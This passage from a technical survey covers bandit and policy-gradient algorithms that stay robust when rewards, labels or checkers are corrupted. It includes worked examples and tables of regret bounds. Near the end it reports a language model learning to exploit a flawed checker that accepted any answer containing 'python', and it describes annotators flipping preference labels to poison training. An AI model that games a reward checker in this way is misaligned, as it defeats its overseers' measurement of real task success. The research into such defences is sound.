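Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to an arbitrary class of reward models. Without a feature vector there is no matrix V, so they measure uncertainty by disagreement. The learner keeps a set of models that fit the past data well. For a new context and action, it looks for the model in this set for which

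|f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ wᵢ(f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ))²)

is largest. Here f̂ is the current fit, z is the new context and action, and the zᵢ are the past ones. The ratio is large if some model agrees with f̂ on nearly all past records but predicts something quite different now. The weight is again the smaller of 1 and α divided by this uncertainty. For linear models, the ratio behaves like the ordinary confidence width.

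The regret bound has the same form as before, with the number of features replaced by the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a class of models can keep surprising the learner. It is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which each new case is still unpredictable from the earlier ones. Regret is of order

√(T · E · ln N) + E · C

where E is the eluder dimension and N is the number of models needed to approximate the whole class closely. For linear models, E and ln N are both about d, which gives d√T + dC again. If rewards are quadratic in ten features, E is of order 100, so each unit of corruption can cost about ten times as much as under a linear model.

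The hard part of the proof is bounding the total uncertainty. Weights cause no difficulty for linear models, because multiplying a linear model by a number gives another linear model. Most other model classes lack this property, so Ye and colleagues sort the rounds into groups with similar uncertainty. Within a group, the weights are nearly equal and cancel out, which leaves the unweighted problem and adds only logarithmic factors to the bound.

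The paper also covers problems in which an action affects what happens next, as when a morning message makes a user less responsive in the afternoon. The learner works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next step, using a separate set of weights for that step. An adversary may falsify both the rewards and the transitions between situations, and C measures how much this changes the fitted targets. For linear problems with d features and H steps per episode, the corruption term is HdC. For an app that uses ten features and treats each day's five decisions as one episode, the term would be up to 50 per unit of corruption instead of 10.

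The main text contains proofs but no experiments. In practice, the learner would have to solve a weighted regression in every round and search the set of plausible models for the largest disagreement. This is easy for linear models but hard for large neural networks.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* (Qi, Ban and colleagues, 2024) replaces that search with a calculation. It uses the gradient of the network's output as the feature vector. The gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters. The width is then √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g/m), where g is the gradient, m is the number of neurons in each layer, and Σ is built from past gradients in the same way that V is built from past features.

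Their simpler algorithm, NeuralUCB-WGD, trains one network by gradient descent and gives less weight to records with a large width. If C is known, the algorithm's regret is of order D√T + D^1.5·C, where D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the gradients vary noticeably.

Their main algorithm, R-NeuralUCB, trains a separate set of network parameters for each action available in the round. It computes a record's weight from three widths: the record's own width when the learner collected it, the width of the action under consideration, and the smallest width among the available actions. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight is

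min(1, α · (smallest width)² / (record's width × action's width))

Suppose α = 2, the learner is choosing between a familiar action with a width of 0.1 and an unfamiliar one with a width of 0.5, and an old record had a width of 0.4. The record gets a weight of 0.5 when the learner evaluates the familiar action and 0.1 when it evaluates the unfamiliar one. Training also penalizes moving the network's parameters away from their random starting values. When the weights are small, this penalty outweighs the records, so the network for an unfamiliar action stays close to its starting parameters and false records have little effect on it.

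R-NeuralUCB's regret bound is of order D√T + DC/b, where b depends on how the gradients vary in the data. Unlike the simpler algorithm's bound, it does not require the learner to know C. But nobody can calculate b before seeing the data, so the bound is little help in predicting how much a given C could increase regret. Both results also assume a very wide network, for which the gradient approximation is accurate.

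Most proofs for neural bandits assume that the learner never sees the same action features twice, or at least that the gradients of different cases are clearly distinct. Qi and colleagues avoid this assumption because an adversary could break it by offering duplicate actions.

In experiments on public datasets with several types of reward corruption, R-NeuralUCB performed better than the baselines and lost less from the corruption. Its main drawback is the computation needed to train a network for every available action in every round. The experiments reduced this computation by starting from the parameters of the last chosen action and adjusting them with a small batch of records. HeartSteps would need two short training runs per decision, but a news site with 20 candidate articles would need 20 for each visitor.

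### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one. A dueling bandit learns from such comparisons, choosing two actions in each round and observing only which one wins. Companies train language models on the same kind of data, which they collect by asking people which of two answers is better. An annotator who wants the model to give harmful answers can reverse the labels.

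Di, He and Gu (2024) study this attack in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. They assume that each action has a hidden reward linear in its features, and that the probability of one action beating another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their rewards. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the true preference, then decides whether to flip the label. Each flip changes the label by 1, so C is the number of flipped labels.

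RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandit) fits the hidden weights by weighted maximum likelihood. It uses the width of the difference between the two actions' features, because a comparison is informative only about how the actions differ. Comparisons of nearly identical actions get full weight, while comparisons of very different actions get a small weight until the learner has seen enough of that kind. The learner chooses the pair that maximises the sum of the two estimated rewards plus β times the width of their feature difference. This favours pairs with high estimated rewards whose comparison would be informative.

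The regret counts the shortfall of both chosen actions and is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is now the smallest slope of the curve rather than of its inverse. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for curves in general. For the logistic curve, however, κ can be tiny. If the features have length at most 1 and the hidden weights have length at most 2, then 1/κ is about 57. With five features, each flipped label then adds about 283 to the bound, before constants.

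A second version, RCDB-S, is designed for the logistic curve. As the learner improves, it mostly compares two good actions, whose rewards are nearly equal, and there the slope is close to its maximum of 0.25. RCDB-S estimates the slope for each pair instead of using the worst case everywhere. Its regret is of order

dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)

where B is the upper limit on the length of the hidden weights. With B = 2, the factor that multiplies d√T falls from 57 to 2.8. The corruption term doesn't improve, and is in fact B times larger, because an adversary can save its flips for the pairs where the slope is smallest. The last term does not grow with T, but for five features it is about 330,000. With all constants set to one, the new bound beats the old one only after about 1.5 million comparisons.

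Di and colleagues also ran simulations with the logistic curve, using random hidden weights scaled to length 2 and actions at the corners of a cube. RCDB had lower regret than earlier dueling algorithms under several types of label flipping. An earlier robust method, by Agarwal and colleagues, covers only a fixed, finite set of actions without contexts, and it assumes the adversary commits to the flips before seeing the learner's choice.

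*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends the corrupted-comparison setting to labels that arrive after an unknown delay and to information that the learner sees only after it has acted, such as how long a reader stayed on a page. Because a confidence weight does not depend on the label, the learner can set it when it chooses the pair, before the label arrives. But it should not count the comparison in its matrix until the label arrives, or it would treat the pair as familiar before learning anything about it.

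## Defences in the choice of actions: elimination, restarts and randomness

A robust estimate of an action's reward helps little once the learner stops trying that action, because no new rewards arrive to correct the estimate. Another family of defences changes which actions the learner tries and leaves the average or least-squares fit nearly unchanged. Researchers first developed these defences for bandits without contexts.

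### A margin for corruption

An elimination learner permanently drops actions that look clearly worse, so a few early false rewards can remove the best one. For the case where an upper limit C on the total corruption is known, Lykouris and colleagues widen the confidence interval around an average of n rewards by C/n, the most that corruption can have shifted that average.

In the five-reward example, action A is worth 0.5 but one of its rewards was 5 too low, and B is worth 0.3. Suppose all other rewards equal their means. A's average after n tries is then 0.5 − 5/n, which is at most 5/n − 0.2 below B's. This gap is always smaller than the two margins combined, 10/n, so the learner never drops A. It drops B after about 75 tries of each action, having lost about 15 in expected reward by choosing B instead of A.

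The margin slows learning even when the data is clean, because the learner would still need about 50 tries of each action before it could drop B.

### Layers that receive less corruption

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T elimination learners, called layers, side by side. In each round the algorithm picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, and only that layer chooses an action and records the reward. A layer picked with probability 1/128 receives on average 1/128 of the corruption, which is less than one unit if the total is 100. This works only if the adversary must choose its changes before the algorithm picks the layer, so the relevant measure of corruption is C∞.

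When a slow layer drops an action, all faster layers must drop it too. The algorithm does not need to know C∞, because one of the layers will be slow enough to tolerate whatever corruption occurs.

However, a slow layer takes many rounds to drop a worse action. Suppose there are two actions, C∞ is 100, and the layer that runs in one round out of 128 needs to try the worse action 500 times before dropping it. Since the layer alternates between the two actions, this takes about 128,000 rounds, and corrupted fast layers may choose the worse action throughout. Corruption therefore multiplies the regret bound. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the worse actions without corruption, and K·C∞ times that sum with it, where Δᵢ is how far action i's average reward falls below the best one.

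### Fewer tries instead of none

BARBAR, the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, never drops an action. Its name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse", where "arm" means an action. BARBAR works in epochs of growing length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates the gap between each action and the best one, using only the rewards from the previous epoch. It then plans a number of tries for each action in proportion to one divided by the squared gap. For example, an action with an estimated gap of 1/4 gets one try for every 64 that go to an action with an estimated gap of 1/32.

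An adversary can make the best action look bad for one epoch, but the algorithm still tries that action some of the time in the next epoch and replaces the false rewards with the new ones. The effect of an epoch's corruption on later gap estimates shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch.

BARBAR also draws the action at random in every round, in the planned proportions. An action drawn in 2% of rounds receives only about 2% of the corruption planned for it, so the same planned corruption moves its average no further than that of an action drawn in half of all rounds. If the learner tried the rare action on a fixed schedule, an adversary could spoil all its rewards with little total corruption.

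The resulting regret bound is of order K·C∞ plus the usual sum of 1/Δᵢ, up to logarithmic factors, so the corruption adds to the usual sum instead of multiplying it. BARBAR does not need C∞ as an input.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor K. The table shows the part of each bound that comes from corruption, without constants and logarithms, for a problem with five actions, four of which are worse than the best by 0.1. The largest possible loss in this problem over a million rounds is 100,000.

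| C∞ | Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | BARBAR | Hu and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

No algorithm can improve on the order of the last column, because an adversary can again make two actions look identical, here for C∞ rounds.

BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its regret bound. Suppose the best action always has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. In one late epoch, an adversary reports 0 for the best action in every round. All actions then look equally good, so BARBAR tries them equally often in the next epoch. That epoch is about K times as long, and the learner tries each of the K − 1 actions with reward 0 on the order of C∞ times.

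The attack works because the length of BARBAR's epochs depends on the rewards. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance, at about the longest BARBAR could have reached, and spend the spare rounds on the action that did best in the previous epoch. The adversary now has to falsify rewards in an epoch that is already K times as long, so the attack needs K times as much corruption to cause about the same loss.

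The BARBAT method suits learners that receive feedback in batches, such as HeartSteps, which updates overnight. It also needs less computation than the main alternative, follow-the-regularised-leader, which solves an optimisation problem in every round.

The constants in BARBAR's proof are far too large for small problems. With two actions, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the first epoch lasts about 18,000 rounds, while a HeartSteps user has 210.

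If all the corruption comes at the start, for example because someone set up a wristband wrongly, an elimination learner only needs to restart from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the bad period lasts 1,000 rounds, the restart at round 1,024 discards all the data from it. The regret is of order C∞ plus the usual sum of 1/Δᵢ, up to logarithms, even if the learner does not know how long the bad period lasts.

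### Phased elimination in linear bandits

With many actions described by features, a learner does not have to try each one, since similar actions inform it about each other. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, adapt elimination to this case for a fixed, finite set of actions. Their algorithm repeats four steps in phases that double in length:

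1. Choose a small set of remaining actions, and the proportions in which to try them, so that the rewards reveal as much as possible about all remaining actions.
2. Try each chosen action its planned number of times, with a minimum for each so that no average rests on very few rewards.
3. Fit the weights by least squares, using only this phase's data.
4. Drop every action whose estimate falls below the best by more than a threshold, which includes an allowance for corruption.

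If the learner knows C, regret is of order √(dT) + d^1.5·C, up to logarithmic factors that include the number of actions. This holds even if the adversary sees each choice before changing the reward. Confidence weights achieve a corruption term of dC, about a third as large with ten features.

If C is unknown, the algorithm starts with a large allowance for corruption and halves it from phase to phase once the phases are long. The adversary can remove the best action only in a late phase, when the allowance has fallen below C. In a phase of m rounds, corruption C moves the estimates by only about C/m, so some action within about C/m of the best must survive. At most about C·m rounds remain, so losing the best action adds at most about C² to the regret. The bound is therefore of little use once C approaches √T.

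Bogunovic and colleagues tested the robust algorithm with five features, 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a corruption level of 150. One attack reversed the sign of the average reward, and another reported −1 whenever the learner tried one of the best three or five remaining actions. Averaged over ten runs, the robust algorithm, LinUCB and Thompson sampling ended with similar regret. But in the two worst runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's flattened out. The results showed the same pattern over forty runs.

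They did not use the constants from the theorem. With those constants, even the version that knows C would have had a threshold of about 59 at the end of the 40,000 rounds. Average rewards can differ by at most 2, so it would not have dropped any actions.

Like MENU, the method has to repeat the same features many times, so it does not work when the actions change every round. Step 1 also assumes that the learner can try whichever action is most informative, but a walking app, for example, cannot schedule 50 messages on cold mornings in June. There is also little point in permanently dropping "a message on a cold morning with 200 recent steps", because that combination may never occur again.

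### When a greedy learner is enough

For changing contexts, Bogunovic and colleagues study the simplest learner possible. It fits least squares to all past data and takes the action with the highest estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty and no defence against corruption. Its regret is nevertheless at most of order

(1/λ₀) · (√(dT) + C log T)

up to logarithms, if the contexts vary enough. The number λ₀ measures this variation. It is the smallest average squared value of an action's features in any direction of feature space, counting only the cases in which the random part of those features makes the action look good.

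With varied contexts, the learner's data soon cover every direction whatever actions it chooses, so it does not need to explore deliberately. After t rounds, the information in each direction is proportional to λ₀t, so the corruption can shift the estimate by at most about C/(λ₀t). Summing this shift over all rounds gives the C log T term in the bound.

The condition is demanding because λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so their average squared values across d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With ten features and a million rounds, the noise term is therefore at least 32,000, compared with 10,000 for an optimistic learner without corruption.

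Realistic cases are much worse. Suppose each feature of an arbitrary feature vector receives a normally distributed random disturbance with standard deviation s. The result then requires s to be at most about 1/√(d log(TKd/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 20 actions and δ = 5%, that limit is about 0.067. At this value, λ₀ is about 0.0003 and the noise term is nearly 10 million, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 2 million.

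λ₀ is often zero. If "send" and "silent" have separate weights, choosing "silent" gives no information about the weights of "send", however much the weather changes. A learner that wrongly stops sending messages in all weathers therefore never starts again, as in the five-reward example.

In simulations with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, the greedy learner's regret under the sign-reversing attack was still growing linearly at the end when contexts did not vary, but was nearly flat when they varied strongly. Strong variation meant that each action's features changed from round to round by nearly as much as the actions differed from one another, which is a demanding condition for a real application.

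Learners did better in a test on MovieLens film ratings, where they chose among 30 randomly drawn films in each of 20,000 rounds. The greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with C = 150. Recovery was easier than in the tests by Garcelon and colleagues because the adversary ran out of budget and the later rewards were genuine.

*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* argues that the condition rarely holds in a bandit, because the learner's own choices bias the features it collects. It also says that LinUCB has constant regret on clean data under similar conditions, so the greedy learner's guarantee may not be the best available.

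### Drawing actions at random

The phased elimination of Bogunovic and colleagues tries each action a planned number of times. Liu and colleagues change one detail. Their learner computes similar proportions but draws the action afresh from them in every round. For a fixed set of actions, regret is then at most of order

d√T + √d·C∞

up to logarithms, if the learner knows C∞. If it knows C instead, a different threshold gives d√T + dC. Both bounds have the best possible order.

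An example with ten actions that share no weights shows why the factor is smaller. The learner draws each action with probability one tenth, so each gets about 100 tries in a phase of 1,000 rounds. If an adversary adds one unit of corruption after seeing the learner draw action A, A's average shifts by about 1/100. If the adversary must choose the corruption before the draw, it affects A only one time in ten, so the expected shift is about 1/1,000.

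When actions share weights, drawing them at random helps less. A unit of corruption placed before the draw can shift an estimate by up to √d/m in a phase of m rounds, compared with d/m for a unit placed after the draw. Once the learner drops every action that looks worse by more than the total shift, it loses at most about √d·C∞/m per round in the next phase, or about √d·C∞ over that phase.

A deterministic learner cannot have this guarantee. An adversary who knows its algorithm and data can calculate its next action and plan a change for that action alone, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any deterministic algorithm to a regret of order d√T + d·C∞. This result applies to planned-count elimination and to the optimistic learner with confidence weights.

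Whether randomness improves the guarantee depends on how much larger C∞ is than C. In the ten-round table of step counts, C was 2,600 and C∞ was 4,000, so with ten features dC is 26,000 and √d·C∞ is about 12,600. In general, √d·C∞ is smaller than dC whenever C∞ is less than √d times C.

This condition will often hold for sensor faults. For example, a band that loses the same number of steps whatever the app does has C∞ equal to C. With ten features, the randomised bound for such a fault is less than a third of the deterministic bound.

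Liu and colleagues also treat a harder problem in which the true weights may change every round. Their randomised learner again reaches a bound of d√T + √d·C∞. When they measure corruption by C, the bound is d^1.5·√T + dC, which has a larger noise term. These results, like the elimination method, assume that the same actions are available in every round.

### Restarts when contexts change

RobustBandit, from *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, works with actions that change every round and does not need C as an input. It runs LinUCB with a wider confidence set and uses a second bandit, an Exp3 learner, to choose the width. It divides the T rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch, Exp3 picks a guess for the corruption level from the list 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and LinUCB restarts with a β that fits the guess. At the end of the epoch, Exp3 receives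 the epoch's total observed reward as the reward for that guess.

A restart limits how long a false reward can do harm. In a million-round test, the recommended epoch length is roughly 22,000 rounds. If false rewards make LinUCB abandon an action that is better by 0.05 per round, the learner loses at most about 1,100 in reward before the restart, but could lose up to 50,000 without one.

But each restart also discards genuine data. With ten features, relearning in about 45 epochs raises the noise term of the bound from 10,000 to about 67,000, before constants and logarithms. Exp3 also has difficulty choosing among the 28 guesses, because it can try each fewer than twice on average.

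The full regret bound is of order √d·(C + 1)·T^(3/4) + d^1.5·C·T^(1/4). With ten features and a million rounds, it is about 100,000 when there is no corruption. Once C reaches about 10, it exceeds a million, the largest possible regret for rewards between 0 and 1. The guarantee also covers an adversary who alters the contexts instead of the rewards, in which case C is the total change to all the feature vectors.

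The tests used C = 100, where the bound guarantees nothing, so their results count as separate evidence. They covered three problems with 20 actions and ten features each:

- In the simulation, the features and weights were random.
- The MovieLens problem had 20 random films and the average taste of 100 random users.
- The Netflix problem used the 2,042 titles with more than 10,000 ratings.

One attack replaced the reward with random noise, and another lowered it to just below the worst action's reward. Both changed the reward only when the learner chose an action from the better half of the actions. Averaged over ten runs, RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy learner.

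A variant that keeps all its data instead of restarting did better still. It lets Exp3 choose a new guess in every round, based on the latest reward. This variant has no proof, and the proof for RobustBandit depends on the restarts. The adversary's 100 units are also small relative to a million rounds, so restarting may hurt more by discarding data than it helps.

### Thompson sampling with a safer posterior

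Thompson sampling explores by drawing its weights at random from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. False rewards shift the posterior, and Garcelon and colleagues' attacks steered Thompson sampling too.

The learner cannot compute the correct posterior because it never sees the true rewards. In *Corruption Robust Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2026) replace it with a pseudo-posterior that false rewards can shift less easily. They prove near-optimal regret under any attack, both for bandits without contexts and for linear contextual bandits, each with a known and with an unknown corruption budget. Their adversary acts after seeing the chosen action, so random draws alone give no protection, and the defence has to come from the pseudo-posterior. With this method, projects like HeartSteps that already use Thompson sampling would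 not have to switch to an optimistic learner.

### Exploring more as corruption grows

Several methods from 2026 make exploration depend on an assumed corruption level. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers platforms that divide attention among sellers or video creators. Its fairness rule lets the learner give one action a higher probability than another only if the first action's true average reward is higher in that context. The learner must therefore give actions equal probability until it has enough data to rank them.

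Corruption can break this rule without visibly affecting regret, because preferring one of two equally good creators loses no reward. Zhang and Wang show that an adversary whose budget hardly grows with T can cause unfair choices in a constant share of all rounds without changing the order of the regret, so an operator who monitors only rewards would not notice.

The robust learner explores more and requires a larger difference between two estimates when the assumed C is larger. For linear rewards, with contexts drawn independently from one distribution, its regret is of order log² T + C, which no fair learner can improve. Without the fairness rule, regret of order log T is possible on clean data.

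When rewards are a smooth but otherwise unknown function of the context, the learner estimates each value from nearby contexts. A larger C requires longer epochs and wider neighbourhoods, so that each estimate averages over more records. With two context variables, reward functions of smoothness 2, and fairly common near-ties between actions (a margin exponent of one half), the regret is of order T^0.5 + C^0.75·T^0.25, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds with C = 100, both terms equal 1,000.

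Zhang and Wang tested the learners on synthetic data and on a simulation of a wine broker's decisions built from real wine measurements. Under attack, the robust versions substantially reduced both unfair choices and lost reward.

Forced exploration also uses up part of the budget in the problems studied in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, where an adversary may falsify costs as well as rewards. If the log records an expensive advertisement as cheap, the learner favours it and overestimates the remaining budget.

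The paper's learner, ROPD, sets a price for each resource, adjusts the prices as it uses the resources, and adds an allowance for corruption to its estimates. With an assumed corruption level Γ, its regret is of order T^(2/3) + Γ·T^(1/3) if it reserves some rounds for random choices. Learning from its ordinary choices instead gives regret of order √T + Γ, but only if those choices happen to produce informative data for every action.

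If the estimates rest on about T^(2/3) random rounds, corruption Γ shifts them by about Γ/T^(2/3). Over T rounds this adds up to Γ·T^(1/3), which matches the rates. For 20,000 rounds and Γ = 200, the two bounds are about 6,200 and 340, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for random exploration is about 18 times as large in this case, but it does not depend on favourable data.

When the corruption level is unknown, the paper uses one estimate from the shared log for every guess at that level and compares several confidence widths around it. It avoids a separate learner for each guess because each would choose different actions and need data that the log doesn't contain.

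*Taming the Monster Every Context* separates exploration from the choice of regression method. Its learner, OE2D, works in epochs and refits only at the start of each one, using the previous epoch's data, so a false reward affects choices in only one epoch. A million rounds take roughly 20 refits. In each context, the learner sets action probabilities that balance choosing actions with high predicted rewards against collecting data that would reveal prediction errors. As in SquareCB, a smaller γ means more exploration.

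The regret bound depends on how accurate the regression is, and an extension covers corrupted rewards. So in principle a designer could use a robust regression, such as a Huber fit, without changing the exploration rule. The guarantee requires contexts drawn independently from one distribution, and a phone user's contexts in successive half-hours do not quite meet that condition.

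## Corrupted rewards in policy-gradient and multi-step learning

Most of the learners so far estimate rewards first and then choose actions from the estimates. A policy-gradient learner instead adjusts the weights φ of its policy directly. After a batch of n rounds it moves them in the direction

ĝ = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − b(sᵢ)) ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the context, action and reward of round i. Moving φ in the direction ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) makes that action more likely in that context. The baseline b(sᵢ) is the reward the learner expected in that context, often a critic's estimate. Actions that earn more than the baseline become more likely. Each reward multiplies its own term, so the formula does not limit the influence of a single round.

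### One false reward in a batch of 100

Suppose the policy has one weight φ and chooses A and B with probability one half each. The direction is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A batch contains 50 tries of each action. All rewards lie between −1 and 1, and they average 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With a baseline of zero, the 100 terms add up to 5, so their average ĝ is 0.05 and the update makes A more likely.

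If one of A's rewards is recorded as −50 instead of 0.5, its term alone is −25. The table shows how several kinds of clipping and scaling change the estimate.

| Treatment of the batch | ĝ |
|---|---|
| No false reward | 0.050 |
| False reward, no clipping | −0.203 |
| Every reward clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.043 |
| ĝ itself clipped to a length of 0.05 | −0.050 |
| Rewards divided by the batch's standard deviation (about 5) | −0.040 |

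Only clipping the individual rewards keeps the sign of the gradient step correct. Clipping the whole gradient, a common setting in deep-learning software, or dividing by the standard deviation shortens the step but leaves it pointing the wrong way.

A single bad batch does little lasting harm. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of A falls to 45%, and the learner keeps collecting uncorrupted rewards for it. But if every batch contains such a corrupted reward, A's observed average is −0.51 and the policy moves permanently to B. With clipping, A's observed average is 0.47 and the policy still moves towards A.

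A false reward also changes the baseline. If the baseline is the batch average, the false reward of −50 lowers it by about 0.5, which makes all the other actions in the batch look better than expected. With 50 tries of each action, these errors cancel. With 60 tries of A and 40 of B, the errors add 0.05 to ĝ, as much as the real difference between the actions. The error favours whichever action the learner tried more often in that batch, so it adds noise without a consistent bias. A critic that scores each action separately can do worse, because its error can favour the same wrong action in every batch.

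### A policy-gradient bandit with a regret bound

If rewards have a known range, a policy-gradient learner can tolerate corruption without any filter. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, prove this for SAMBA, an existing algorithm for bandits without contexts. SAMBA starts with equal probabilities, and the action with the highest probability is the leader. In each round it draws an action and receives a reward R between 0 and 1:

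- If the action is not the leader, its probability p rises by αpR, which SAMBA takes from the leader.
- If the action is the leader, every other action's probability p falls by αp²R divided by the leader's probability, and the leader gains the total.

On average, another action therefore gains αp² times its own mean reward and loses αp² times the leading action's mean reward, so it catches up only if its mean reward is higher.

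SAMBA computes its next action probabilities from only the current ones and the latest reward, so it uses a false reward only once, whereas a ridge estimate keeps it in its sum. When the best action already has at least half the probability, the effect of a corruption of size c takes at most about 4c/Δ rounds to wear off, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best action. With Δ = 0.1, the effect of one unit of corruption wears off within about 40 rounds.

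The resulting regret is of order K log T/Δ + C/Δ. The adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws an action, so C is the worst-case level C∞. The learner does not need to know C. The factor 1/Δ on C, which is absent from Hu and Chen's bound, matters when some actions are much worse than the second-best one. If all the worse actions fall short of the best by the same Δ, each recovery round adds only Δ to the regret, and the loss from corruption is again of order C. BARBAR's regret grows with log² T even on clean data, because it tries every action about log T times in each of about log T epochs.

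The guarantee requires α to be below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best action's mean reward. For r* = 0.9, the limit is 0.125 when Δ = 0.1 but 0.011 when Δ = 0.01. To choose α, a designer must therefore know roughly how close the mean rewards of the best two actions are. Above the limit, the proof does not show that the best action recovers after another has taken the lead.

The simulations ran for 100,000 rounds. The table gives average regret when 3,000 units of corruption arrived one after another from round 25,000.

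| Actions | SAMBA | Elimination with known C | BARBAR | Online mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 630 | 1,474 | 2,011 | 2,038 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 3,520 | 3,599 | 3,323 |
| 30 | 3,534 | 12,661 | 10,695 | 10,189 |

This schedule probably suits SAMBA because by round 25,000 the best action should have most of the probability, and the probabilities of the others change only in proportion to p². With other schedules, including corruption from the first round, SAMBA still had the lowest regret in most settings, but its lead shrank as C grew. SAMBA took 2.3 seconds per run, compared with 1,733 for mirror descent.

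### Wrong rewards in language-model training

Policy gradients are also the standard way to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. Each problem is a single step in which the prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and a program returns a reward of 1 or 0. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO has no critic (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

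No reward can be −50 here, so the damage depends on how often the checker errs and on which answers. Suppose it randomly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones. Correct answers then receive J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more reward on average than wrong ones. Learning still moves in the right direction while J is positive, but more slowly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and finds that this roughly holds. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flipped rewards in training on 10,239 programming problems. At J = 0.3, the score fell from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs, and to 14.6 when most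 accepted wrong ones.

Flipping individual rewards does more harm than flipping the rewards of whole groups, where a group is all the answers to one prompt. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping up to 15% of groups reduced performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers reduced it by 3 to 4.7 points. The group baseline probably explains this. If all 16 answers to an easy prompt are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and produces no gradient, but flipping only one reward gives that correct answer a score of −3.9.

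Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct first attempts fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

Wrong answer keys are another source of false rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that models learn well even when every key is wrong. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. After removing these, they trained a model on the remaining 12,769 problems, and it scored 8 to 10% lower than with correct keys. The wrong keys were a model's own mistakes, so the policy could earn rewards by repeating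 errors it already tended to make.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training algorithms with half the answer keys wrong, including methods that correct for known error rates, adaptive clipping and filtering of uninformative groups. None did noticeably better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% below training on clean data. Correcting the data did help. They corrected 372 of 600 database questions, and training on the set with the annotators' original errors gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

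GRPO's clipping limits how far one batch can change the probability of an answer, but it does not limit the reward itself. It still helps somewhat. In one study in the survey, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points without this clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

### How a false reward spreads to earlier states

In multi-step problems, an action also affects the next situation, or state. The learner maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ for a discount γ below 1. Its critic estimates the value V(s) of each state s, which is the discounted sum of rewards expected from that state.

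The critic usually learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it changes V(s) by a step size η times

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The target for one state thus contains the estimate for the next. This is bootstrapping, and it passes errors backwards.

Suppose an agent repeatedly walks through states 1 to 5 in order, with all true rewards equal to zero, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. On one pass, the reward in state 5 is recorded as −50. The table shows the errors after that pass and after later passes with correct rewards.

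| Later correct passes | Error in state 5 | Error in state 4 | Error in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.50 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.74 | −1.74 | −0.78 |
| 20 | −0.61 | −1.22 | −1.16 |

After 20 passes, the errors in states 3 and 4 are about twice as large as the error in state 5, although neither state received a false reward. An actor that relies on these values will avoid actions that lead towards state 5, starting several steps before the fault. A single-step learner would have an error only in state 5.

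Persistent errors add up in the same way. A sensor that reads every reward 0.1 too low lowers every value by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99.

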